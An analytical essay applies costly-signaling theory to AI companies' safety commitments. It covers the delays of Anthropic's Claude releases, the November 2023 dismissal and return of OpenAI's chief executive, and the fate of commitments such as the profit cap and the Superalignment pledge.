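# Whose Disposition a Corporate Safety Signal Reveals: Founders, Boards, Staff or the Firm

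## Costly safety signals and who may be behind them

A costly signal is an act that reveals something about the actor because a different kind of actor would have found the sacrifice too great. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) send such signals when they delay a product, pay for tests that no law requires, or accept limits on their own later choices. Customers, regulators, investors and job applicants infer from these acts that the company has a safety disposition, meaning a readiness to give up money, speed or market position to reduce the risk from its products. But the inference may hold only for the people who made the choice, and they can leave the company.

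Anthropic, an American AI developer, made one such choice in the summer of 2022, when it had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but did not release it. Its rival OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. On a podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had feared that an early release would push other companies to launch models without proper safety checks, NDTV reported. He also called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

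Sources differ on whose caution the delay reflected. TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, a profile that draws on a long interview with Amodei, calls the delay "his decision", while Amodei himself said "we" on the podcast. *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a policy brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), credits Anthropic as a whole. The difference matters for predicting what Anthropic will do in ten years. If the caution was Amodei's, the company would lose it when he left, but if it was the company's, a successor would make the same kind of choice.

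### How a cost can carry information

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic logic of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using the example of job applicants. An employer cannot see, before hiring, how productive an applicant will be, a hidden trait that economists call the applicant's type. Asking does not help, because an unproductive applicant can claim to be productive as easily as a productive one can. Education can help only if it costs productive people less than unproductive people, in money, time or effort. If it costs everyone the same, everyone who faces the same wage offer will choose the same amount of it, and the employer learns nothing.

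In Spence's numerical example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer believes that anyone with education of at least *y\** is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. A less productive applicant nets 1 with no education and 2 − *y\** with education *y\**, and so will stay uneducated if 1 > 2 − *y\**. A more productive applicant will get the education if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when 1 < *y\** < 2.

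At a threshold of 1.5, the less productive applicant would net 0.5 from education and prefers the plain wage of 1, while the more productive applicant nets 1.25 and enrolls. At 0.8, the less productive applicant would net 1.2, so both groups enroll and the employer's belief is false. At 2.5, nobody enrolls. A signal can therefore fail to separate the types because it is too easy to send, or because it is so demanding that even the more productive type won't send it.

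A company considering a delay faces a similar calculation. Let *L* be the profit it expects to lose by delaying, *B* the commercial benefit of a reputation for care, and *s* the value a careful decision-maker puts on avoiding the risk. A careless company delays if *B* exceeds *L*, while a careful one delays if *B* + *s* exceeds *L*. Observers can tell the two apart only when *L* lies between *B* and *B* + *s*.

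The delay of Claude is a weaker signal than its cost suggests. A reputation for safety has commercial value, and Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credited it with helping the company win over big business. The larger that benefit, the more a careless company would pay to look careful. TIME put the likely cost of the decision in the billions of dollars, but that estimate came after ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment. How much the delay reveals about the decision-makers' caution depends on the loss they expected at the time, and few people in the summer of 2022 expected a chatbot to be worth so much. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner noted that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". Amodei told TIME that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut", and the race he hoped to avoid began anyway.

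After a recruit has worked for some months, the employer in Spence's model learns how productive the recruit is and corrects any mistaken belief about what education indicates. Outsiders seldom get such a correction about an AI company's safety disposition, because careful and careless developers can look alike until they face a hard choice or have an accident.

Spence's applicant is also a single person, who brings both the hidden trait and the diploma to the job. Economists have since extended the idea to firms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), describing the work for which Spence shared that year's economics prize, mentioned dividends as a way for firms to show investors that they are profitable. A firm's profitability lies largely in its products, customers and contracts, so much of it remains when a manager resigns. A readiness to give up profit for safety, however, is a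 preference, so either somebody has to hold it or some rule has to take its place.

In international relations, Patell and Guest (2026) call this difficulty the type shift problem. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, asks how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Standard signaling models assume that a state's type stays fixed, but they observe that new people take over the decisions and the people who stay may change their aims. A signal that would convince observers if type were fixed can therefore fail. They also describe a power shift problem, in which a sacrifice made under today's constraints reveals little about conduct once the stakes have grown. Both problems have close parallels in a company whose revenue multiplies within a few years. The analogy is limited because courts can enforce a company's charter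 and contracts against its later managers, whereas a sovereign state has few comparable ways to bind its next government. Game theorists have also built reputation models in which one decision-maker replaces another.

### Four kinds of cost

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down or failing to deliver. The brief applies four mechanisms from the scholarly literature to AI:

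- Tying hands means making a public commitment in front of an audience that can hold the sender to it. A developer's public promise to test and evaluate its models is an example.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in facilities for testing AI systems.
- Installment costs fall due in the future. CSET's examples include continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers.
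- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover some of them later, depending on what it does. Investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can better understand, belongs here.

The general definition covers only penalties for breaking one's word, which is how tying hands works, while the list also includes sunk and installment costs, which a sender bears whether or not it keeps its word. The political scientist Kai Quek added installment and reducible costs to the two older mechanisms. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) sorted costs by whether the sender bears them now or later and whether the amount depends on what happens afterwards. The sender bears sunk and reducible costs now, and installment and tied-hands costs later. Only reducible and tied-hands costs depend on later conduct. Quek then ran experiments on how credible people found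 each kind of signal. High costs raised credibility under all four mechanisms, but low costs did so only when they were reducible. These experiments measured what observers believe, not whether senders go on to keep their promises.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared OpenAI's publication of a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023 with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks received the system card, a document on the model's risks and testing, well. The three judged it less effective as a broader sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the company's other conduct overshadowed it. The release of ChatGPT four months earlier had created a sense of urgency at large technology companies, some of which sped up or bypassed their internal safety and ethics reviews; Google created a fast-track "green lane" for new products. Imbrie, Daniels and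 Toner viewed Anthropic more favorably, writing that by holding Claude back it had shown a willingness to avoid that kind of "frantic corner-cutting". According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, this judgment contributed to a quarrel between OpenAI's chief executive and Toner, then one of its directors.

The brief classifies the delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue. Whether or not that label fits, Anthropic had no further installments to pay or withhold once Claude was on sale, so the delay did not bind anyone who might run the company afterwards.

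Other signals affect a successor in different ways. Quek distinguished between installment costs that the sender must keep paying and those it might stop paying. A company's yearly spending on safety research is the second kind, because a new chief executive can cut the budget. Breaking a public promise invites criticism, but a newcomer can present the promise as a predecessor's mistake. Reducible costs give a successor a selfish reason to carry on. A company that has already paid to make its models interpretable can recover that money only by continuing to build on the work.

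### Who can decide for a company

The law treats a company as a single person, which is partly why people speak of what "Anthropic" wants, but several groups within a company hold different powers. Shareholders own the company, elect its directors, and vote on a sale or merger. Their votes are usually proportional to their shares, though some companies issue a class of shares with extra votes. The directors together form the board, which has legal authority over the company's affairs and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive runs the business day to day, decides what to build and when to launch it, and often controls much of the information the directors rely on.

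Some companies have a nonprofit parent, which has no shareholders and can choose the company's directors. The nonprofit's directors commonly pick their successors, so investors cannot vote them out. Employees have no vote in most American companies, but they can leave, and the threat of leaving gives them influence where their skills are scarce. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, pressure from the staff and Microsoft led to his return within five days, The Decoder reported.

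Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Directors of an ordinary corporation who give up revenue for safety generally have to defend the choice as good for shareholders in the long run, while directors of a public benefit corporation can also appeal to the stated purpose. However, the law lets them decide how much weight each interest gets, and in Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance. The legal form therefore gives careful directors more freedom to act on their concerns, but it doesn't ensure that directors will be careful.

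A delay like Claude's requires several of these groups to agree, or at least not to object. A chief executive may propose it, but directors could object, investors could press for revenue and engineers could leave for a competitor. The delay alone does not show which of them cared about safety and which merely went along.

### Four possible senders and a rival explanation

The sender of a signal is the person or group whose choice produced it. One way to identify the sender is to see how long the conduct continues after the people who can decide what the company does are replaced, because each possible sender implies a different pattern.

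The act may also have come from circumstances and reveal nobody's disposition. A company may hold back a product because a regulator requires it, its lawyers fear lawsuits, or an accident has made customers nervous. For example, the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounted that Anthropic released a later model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on June 9, 2026, and that the US government ordered restrictions within days. An observer who knew only that access had narrowed might have mistaken the government's caution for Anthropic's. Regulation is a poor explanation for the 2022 delay, because no American law then required developers to test a chatbot before release. More ordinary circumstances, such as an unfinished product or a shortage of computing power, are harder for outsiders to rule out, because the main evidence of motive is Amodei's own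 account.

| Source of the act | Where the disposition lies | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Founder or chief executive | One person's preferences | Conduct changes after this person leaves, even if the directors and staff stay |
| Board | The views of a majority of directors | Conduct survives a new chief executive and changes when enough seats change hands |
| Staff | Preferences common among employees who are hard to replace | Conduct survives new leaders and directors, and shifts through hiring and departures |
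| The firm | Its charter, rules and routines | Conduct survives the replacement of leader, directors and staff |
| Circumstances | Nobody's preferences: regulation, liability or a recent accident | Turnover makes little difference; conduct changes with the circumstances, and rivals facing the same ones act alike |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because both imply that the company's conduct will stay the same after its people leave. An observer can tell them apart only if the law or the market changes, or if a rival company under the same pressures behaves differently.

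Real turnover is also hard to interpret, because a new chief executive often brings in new managers, and a buyer may replace the board and the leadership together, so several explanations fit the same change. Boards tend to choose successors who share their views, which can make a leader's disposition look like the firm's. Employees may also resign because the company has already become less careful, in which case their departure is a result of the change and not its cause. For rules, it also matters how easily they can be repealed, since a safety policy that the board can repeal by a simple majority will last only as long as that majority wants it. A founder who stays for twenty years may come to see safety differently, so conduct can shift without any turnover.

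In April 2026, Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company judged that the model's cybersecurity abilities made a broad release irresponsible, and it gave access only to selected technology partners. Anthropic had far more revenue at stake than during the first delay four years earlier. Amodei was chief executive both times, so the second delay cannot show whether the decisions reflected his disposition or the company's.

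## OpenAI in November 2023: board, chief executive and staff

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023, and nearly all the company's employees then threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Outsiders saw no such open quarrel between Anthropic's chief executive, directors and staff over either of its delays. Because the possible senders at OpenAI acted against one another, their separate conduct reveals more about each of them than a joint decision would.

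Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Several directors and executives testified about Altman's dismissal. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that he said he would appeal. Because the jury ruled on timing, the verdict does not settle whose account of November 2023 is correct.

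### A nonprofit board in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work, would benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise capital and kept the nonprofit's board in charge. Investors could buy a share of future profits, up to a cap, but could not vote for directors. Under a 2023 agreement, Microsoft was to receive 49 percent of the profits and the nonprofit 2 percent until outside investors had collected their capped returns. These figures come from a filing by Musk's lawyers, excerpted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026).

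This structure was arguably a costly signal. Investors had put in billions of dollars while accepting that a board with an independent majority could overrule the people running the business. The independent directors held no equity, so they would not gain financially if the company put profit first. An observer could reasonably treat the firm, through its charter, as the sender of the signal and expect the arrangement to outlast any one chief executive.

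Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of CSET. A majority required four votes, so the independent directors could remove Altman only if one of the insiders joined them.

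Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, available online) that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that it had not been feasible until a run of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023. The nonprofit's power over the company did not change when they left, but the board's willingness to use it against Altman depended on who the directors were.

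### The stalled appointments and the quarrel over Toner's brief

The directors knew that new members could shift the balance of power on the board, and they could not agree on whom to add. Heath reported that they considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with a commercial startup background instead, and that he contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding a safety expert.

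The existing seats were also in dispute. In April 2023 Altman wrote to the board that D'Angelo should step down over a conflict of interest, because Quora had a product built on AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner testified that this was not a conflict under the standard the directors had agreed, which covered people closely involved with companies training rival models. She believed Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. Altman's objection could have been sincere, since a director who is also a customer and sells rivals' models has divided interests.

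Toner's seat came into question in October, after she and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET brief that judged Anthropic's restraint more favorably than OpenAI's conduct. According to Fortune (2024), she later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, and that directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed she said Toner should obviously leave. Replacing Toner with an ally of Altman would have reduced the votes against him from four to three out of six.

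Sutskever also objected to the brief. He testified that he found it strange for Toner, an OpenAI director, to write it, that doing so was close to "obviously inappropriate", and that at one point he supported removing her from the board. Yet within weeks he voted with her to dismiss Altman. His vote is therefore weak evidence of whether he shared her view of OpenAI's safety record.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for written evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He used a form of disappearing email and kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions "disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati had taken concerns to the board, but the public learned this only in March 2024, when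 Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, posted the news.

### November 17 to 22, day by day

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday, November 16 (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They made Murati interim chief executive.

On Friday, November 17, the board announced on OpenAI's website that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that it had lost confidence in him (OpenAI, 2023). The statement included no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chair but said he would stay at the company. He quit that afternoon, and three more people followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). O'Brien (2023) reported that Microsoft initially accepted the change and said it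 remained committed to Murati and her team.

**Saturday, November 18.** The directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever said the talks took place on Saturday or Sunday, and he did not know which side had approached the other. He opposed a merger but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

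At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied to the effect that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner also said a company lawyer tried to pressure her with what she regarded as an intimidation tactic.

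On Sunday, November 19, Altman and the directors negotiated over his return without success. The directors issued a statement saying that the dismissal was the only way to defend the mission and that Altman's lack of transparency had kept them from supervising the company. Murati told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she would not sign what appears to have been this statement. She also texted Altman that night that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

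On Monday, November 20, Nadella offered everyone at OpenAI a job at a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Employees circulated a letter demanding that the directors reinstate both men and resign, and threatening to accept Microsoft's offer otherwise. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. Field wrote that more than 750 people signed within days, roughly 97 percent of a staff that press reports then put at about 770. Also on Monday, Shear posted that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

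Late on the evening of Tuesday, November 21, California time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. D'Angelo kept his seat on an initial board with two newcomers, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. An outside review of the affair was to follow.

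By Wednesday, November 22, OpenAI had its old chief executive back and a mostly new board. The nonprofit still formally controlled the business, as it had the week before.

### Safety signal or judgment on candor

The board said it dismissed Altman over his honesty, and did not mention a dangerous product or reckless speed. On December 8, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had accurately described their reasons. It also found that their decision followed from a breakdown of trust between them and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners.

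The two most senior employees who contributed to the board's concerns gave similar accounts. Murati testified that her criticisms were "completely management related". Sutskever's memo concerned deception and rivalry among executives. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he connected this to the mission at the trial, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. But that is an argument that a badly run company will do everything badly, including safety.

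McCauley's testimony complicates the picture. Asked about the incidents behind the dismissal, she agreed that six had played a part:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding a safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which she regarded as a misrepresentation.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review.
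- He did not inform the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He misrepresented what McCauley had said about Toner's future on the board.
- He claimed that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need the safety board's review.

The safety board in these incidents reviewed models before deployment and was separate from the company's board of directors. Four of the six items concern the safety board or the missing safety expert. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati supported the last one in sworn testimony, saying Altman had wrongly told her that the lawyers had cleared a model to bypass the safety board.

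McCauley's list is consistent with WilmerHale's finding. A director may have no view on whether GPT-4 Turbo is dangerous and still object to a false report about its review, because a board that gets false reports cannot find out whether anything is dangerous. Toner gave a similar reason when she testified that the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). On this reading, the directors were defending their ability to supervise. Supervision protects a nonprofit's finances and independence as well as safety, so directors with little interest in AI risk might have fired a chief executive over the same conduct.

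Both bodies of evidence have limits. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers weighed the safety-panel incidents. The committee that received the findings served a board whose new members got their seats through the settlement. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be disinterested, because Altman had proposed him as a director before the crisis and the two had many connections. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. WilmerHale did not fully vindicate either side. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but too quickly and without a full inquiry or a hearing for Altman. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

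The testimony against Altman also has gaps. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati for the account of GPT-4 Turbo, had never spoken to the company lawyer involved, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety panel. He said the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Sutskever's evidence is somewhat more credible because he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion when he testified, so damaging its chief executive in court was against his financial interest.

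### What the directors knew about the price

As with the delay of Claude, the loss that matters is the one the senders expected, and the directors seem to have expected a small one on Thursday. WilmerHale found that they thought the dismissal would ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". A director who expects a personnel change to do little harm can vote for it without much concern for safety or candor.

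By Sunday night, senior people had resigned and the executives had predicted the company's destruction, yet the directors reaffirmed their decision and appointed an outsider. Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and did not want his "hand on agi". This was her summary, written during the dispute, but it fits Toner's remark about the mission and the interest in a merger with Anthropic. Because the directors could see the likely consequences by Sunday, their decision to hold firm is much better evidence than the original vote that some of them would give up a great deal for what they took to be the mission. It is evidence only about those individuals, and all but one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal were about to leave the board.

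The independent directors would not have borne most of this loss themselves. They held no equity, though they risked losing their seats and faced public criticism. Founders who delay a product give up some of their own fortune, whereas these directors were risking employees' and investors' money. Having no financial stake made it easier for them to act on the mission, but it also made their willingness to sacrifice the company less informative about what they would have given up themselves.

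Their retreat on Tuesday is ambiguous too. Once Nadella had offered to hire the whole staff, holding firm would no longer have stopped or slowed the work, because the same people could have built similar systems inside Microsoft with no nonprofit board above them. A director who cared only about safety might have conceded then and bargained over the next board's members. Sutskever said he reversed his position because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. He testified that he had not worried about losing his shares, which were worth about $4 billion at the time.

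### Loyalty, process or money

The letter is the best available record of what the staff wanted, and it supports at least three readings.

Loyalty to Altman fits the order of events. Brockman and Pachocki left on Friday, before there was a letter or any job offer from Microsoft. Over the weekend hundreds of employees posted hearts in support of Altman's return, along with the line that OpenAI was "nothing without its people". The signatories also proposed to follow him to a new employer, though they could have objected to the board's methods without doing so. Two of the signatures count against this reading. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever had written the memo that called him a liar. Both stood by their criticisms under oath years later, so signing did not require trust in Altman. The letter does not show how many less prominent employees shared their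 reservations.

The letter's wording supports the view that staff signed because they distrusted the board's process. The signatories wrote that the way the directors had handled the dismissal had jeopardized their work and undermined the mission, and they objected to the replacement of Murati as interim chief executive after two days. WilmerHale later made similar criticisms, and even Sutskever agreed that the directors had rushed. But people who object to a process ordinarily ask for reasons, an inquiry or a hearing, and the signatories wanted the directors to resign and Altman to return before any inquiry had begun. Their complaint about Murati was also partly mistaken, since Toner testified that Murati had been unwilling to stay on unless the board did more to legitimize its decision.

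Employees had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse of the company would have ended the deal. During the crisis OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares, or $29 billion with them, according to messages that Heath reported. Spread evenly over 770 people, $25 billion comes to about $32 million each, though the real holdings were surely very unequal. The financial explanation for signing rests on a motive and hardly at all on observed choices. A test would compare how readily employees with few shares, or recent hires with none vested, signed relative to the others. But only about 20 people did not sign, which is too few for a useful comparison,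 and no list of holdings is public.

Lightcap's estimate also bears on how much employees risked by threatening to leave. He made it while Microsoft was discussing how to hire them, which suggests that both companies expected to have to compensate people who moved. An employee who signed on Monday had a job waiting and some prospect of keeping the money, while refusing to sign meant standing apart from nearly every colleague. Under those conditions almost anyone would sign, whatever they believed. A letter signed by 97 percent of a workforce does not separate the types, just as education does not in Spence's model when it is too easy to get. The letter was therefore poor evidence of the staff's motives, though it was excellent evidence of their power.

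The employees' signatures were also poor evidence of their safety disposition. They were choosing between a chief executive they knew and directors who had explained almost nothing, not between a safer product and a more profitable one. Toner testified that Murati, the chief technology officer, seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to its decision. If employees had learned on Friday that Murati had raised concerns with the board, and that some of the incidents involved safety reviews, fewer might have signed, though no one can say how many fewer.

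Loyalty probably explains the early resignations better than the other two motives. For the letter as a whole, no single motive may have dominated, since all three gave staff a reason to sign and Microsoft had removed much of the risk of doing so.

### What the nonprofit structure was worth on November 22

Before November 17, an observer might have trusted OpenAI because a nonprofit board controlled it. That trust depended on believing both that the directors would act against the company's commercial leadership if they thought the mission required it and that their decision would stand.

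The week's events mostly supported the first belief. Directors without a financial stake had used their legal power against a successful chief executive, at a company worth tens of billions of dollars, and had held out for days as the consequences grew worse. But the belief was about particular people, and three of the four who signed the dismissal were now leaving. The observer knew little about how Taylor and Summers would handle a similar conflict. They had joined on terms that restored Altman, so it was reasonable to expect them to be more cautious about removing him again.

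The second belief had failed its only serious test. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not keep the company running without him once the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the main investor, offered them jobs. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote, but together they had a practical veto that was not in the charter.

The more an observer blamed the defeat on the directors' own mistakes, the less it should have lowered the observer's confidence that the board could make a contested decision stick. Suppose that confidence had been 70 percent, and that a weak board would suffer such a reversal 90 percent of the time and a strong board 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, confidence should fall to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.27), or about 34 percent. If the directors handled the decision so poorly that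 even a strong board would have lost half the time, confidence should fall only to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.27), or about 56 percent. These inputs are invented, but confidence should fall whenever a weak board was likelier to lose than a strong one.

There was a case for the higher figure. The directors had given employees no example of the conduct they objected to, had not warned Microsoft, and had chosen an interim chief executive who soon sided with Altman. A board that announced a specific danger, with evidence the company's engineers could check, might have split the staff. The events of November leave open whether such a board would win, but they show that it would need many employees to support it, or at least to stay, and the nonprofit structure gave the directors no way to secure either.

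On November 22 the observer therefore had reason to stop relying on the charter alone to predict how OpenAI would behave when safety and revenue conflicted. A better forecast would have started with Altman, whose position was now stronger than before the dismissal, and with the employees, whose safety disposition the week had not tested. The new board still mattered because it had the same legal powers as the old one, but it had yet to show whether it would use them against Altman. The observer had no grounds to conclude that OpenAI had chosen profit over safety that week, because none of the parties had put that choice to the others. The observer also could not yet see the testimony about safety reviews, which became public only through the lawsuit.

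## OpenAI after the crisis: which signals lasted

Before November 2023, OpenAI had sent four safety signals that outsiders can track over time: nonprofit control of the business, a cap on investors' profits, a promise to help a safer rival, and a pledge of computing power for safety research. OpenAI dissolved the safety research team within a year of the pledge and removed the profit cap in October 2025. The promise to help a rival is still on OpenAI's website but has not been tested. Nonprofit control also continues, though OpenAI proposed to end it in 2024 and changed course under pressure from two state attorneys general.

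| Signal | Who sent it, and when | What it cost | Who left | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | OpenAI's founders, 2015; the nonprofit's board kept control of the for-profit arm in 2019 | Investors had no vote for directors | Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman, November 2023 | Continues under a mostly new board, through special shares since October 2025 |
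| Profit cap | OpenAI and its investors, 2019 | Investors gave up any returns above the cap | The same three directors | Ordinary shares replaced it in October 2025 |
| Promise to assist a safer project | OpenAI, in its 2018 Charter | Nothing until such a project comes close to success | Sutskever, among other early leaders | Still posted, but absent from the principles Altman published in April 2026 |
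| Superalignment pledge | OpenAI, with Sutskever and Jan Leike as team leaders, July 2023 | A fifth of the computing power secured by then, over four years | Sutskever and Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 |

Altman was chief executive when OpenAI made the research pledge, proposed to end nonprofit control and removed the cap, so a change of chief executive does not explain any of these reversals.

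### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever would lead it with Leike, who ran OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. The company promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power, or compute, it had secured to date. Leike posted that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

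The pledge was looser than the headline figure suggests. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years in which the company's total supply was likely to grow quickly. If OpenAI used ten times the July 2023 amount over those years, the pledge would come to 2 percent of the total. OpenAI also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could arguably have counted other teams' work toward the pledge.

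Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised compute. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips to train and run AI models, even though its budget never came close to 20 percent. If the compute had been spread evenly over the four years, the team would have received a little over 4 percent of the July 2023 amount by May 2024, ten months in (20 × 10/48).

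Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024, and Leike resigned within a day. Leike then wrote on social media that his team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining work into other research groups. eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* recounts a 2026 New Yorker report that the team's resources had fallen far short of the pledge. When the magazine asked to speak with someone at OpenAI who worked on existential safety, a spokesperson said he did not know the term.

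The two resignations look more like a result of the shortage than its cause. If Fortune's sources are right that the team never got its compute, the shortage dates back to the months before the crisis, when Sutskever still sat on the board. He and Leike plainly wanted the research done, but other executives decided who got the chips, so an observer needed to know how willing those executives were to commit chips to the research. The pledge was an installment cost, which OpenAI could stop incurring at any time, and the company did not publish figures that would have let outsiders check whether it was providing the compute.

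Fortune's sources were anonymous, and people close to a failed project have a reason to blame its budget. But their anonymity is understandable, because OpenAI was in a dispute that month over exit agreements that restricted what former employees could say. Leike made a similar complaint under his own name.

### The cap on profits

In its 2023 strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI presented its cap on investors' returns as a safety measure. It argued that the cap would give investors less incentive to seek profit "without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

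A capped investor gives up nothing until returns reach the cap, so the sacrifice matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that all the capped claims on OpenAI came to $3 trillion. At a company value of $500 billion, the nonprofit's 2 percent share under the 2023 agreement would be worth $10 billion. At $10 trillion, investors would reach their caps and the nonprofit's share would be worth roughly $7 trillion.

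Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has held ordinary equity instead. KPBS (2025) reported that its stake was about 26 percent, worth $130 billion at the time. If later share sales did not dilute it, the same stake would be worth $2.6 trillion in a $10 trillion company. On these invented figures, the change left the Foundation better off in the modest case and worse off in the extreme one, which the cap was meant for. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, argues that the cap also limited investors' influence in futures where OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful.

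The cap was part of an agreement between the nonprofit and its investors, so the two sides could replace it. By 2025, investors wanted returns above the cap, and the company wanted more of their money. The Fletcher School describes raising that money as the main goal of the restructuring. The directors who had held out against Altman in 2023 might have objected, but most of them had left.

### The promise to assist a safer project

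In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI warns of a race to build AGI without time for safety precautions. It commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

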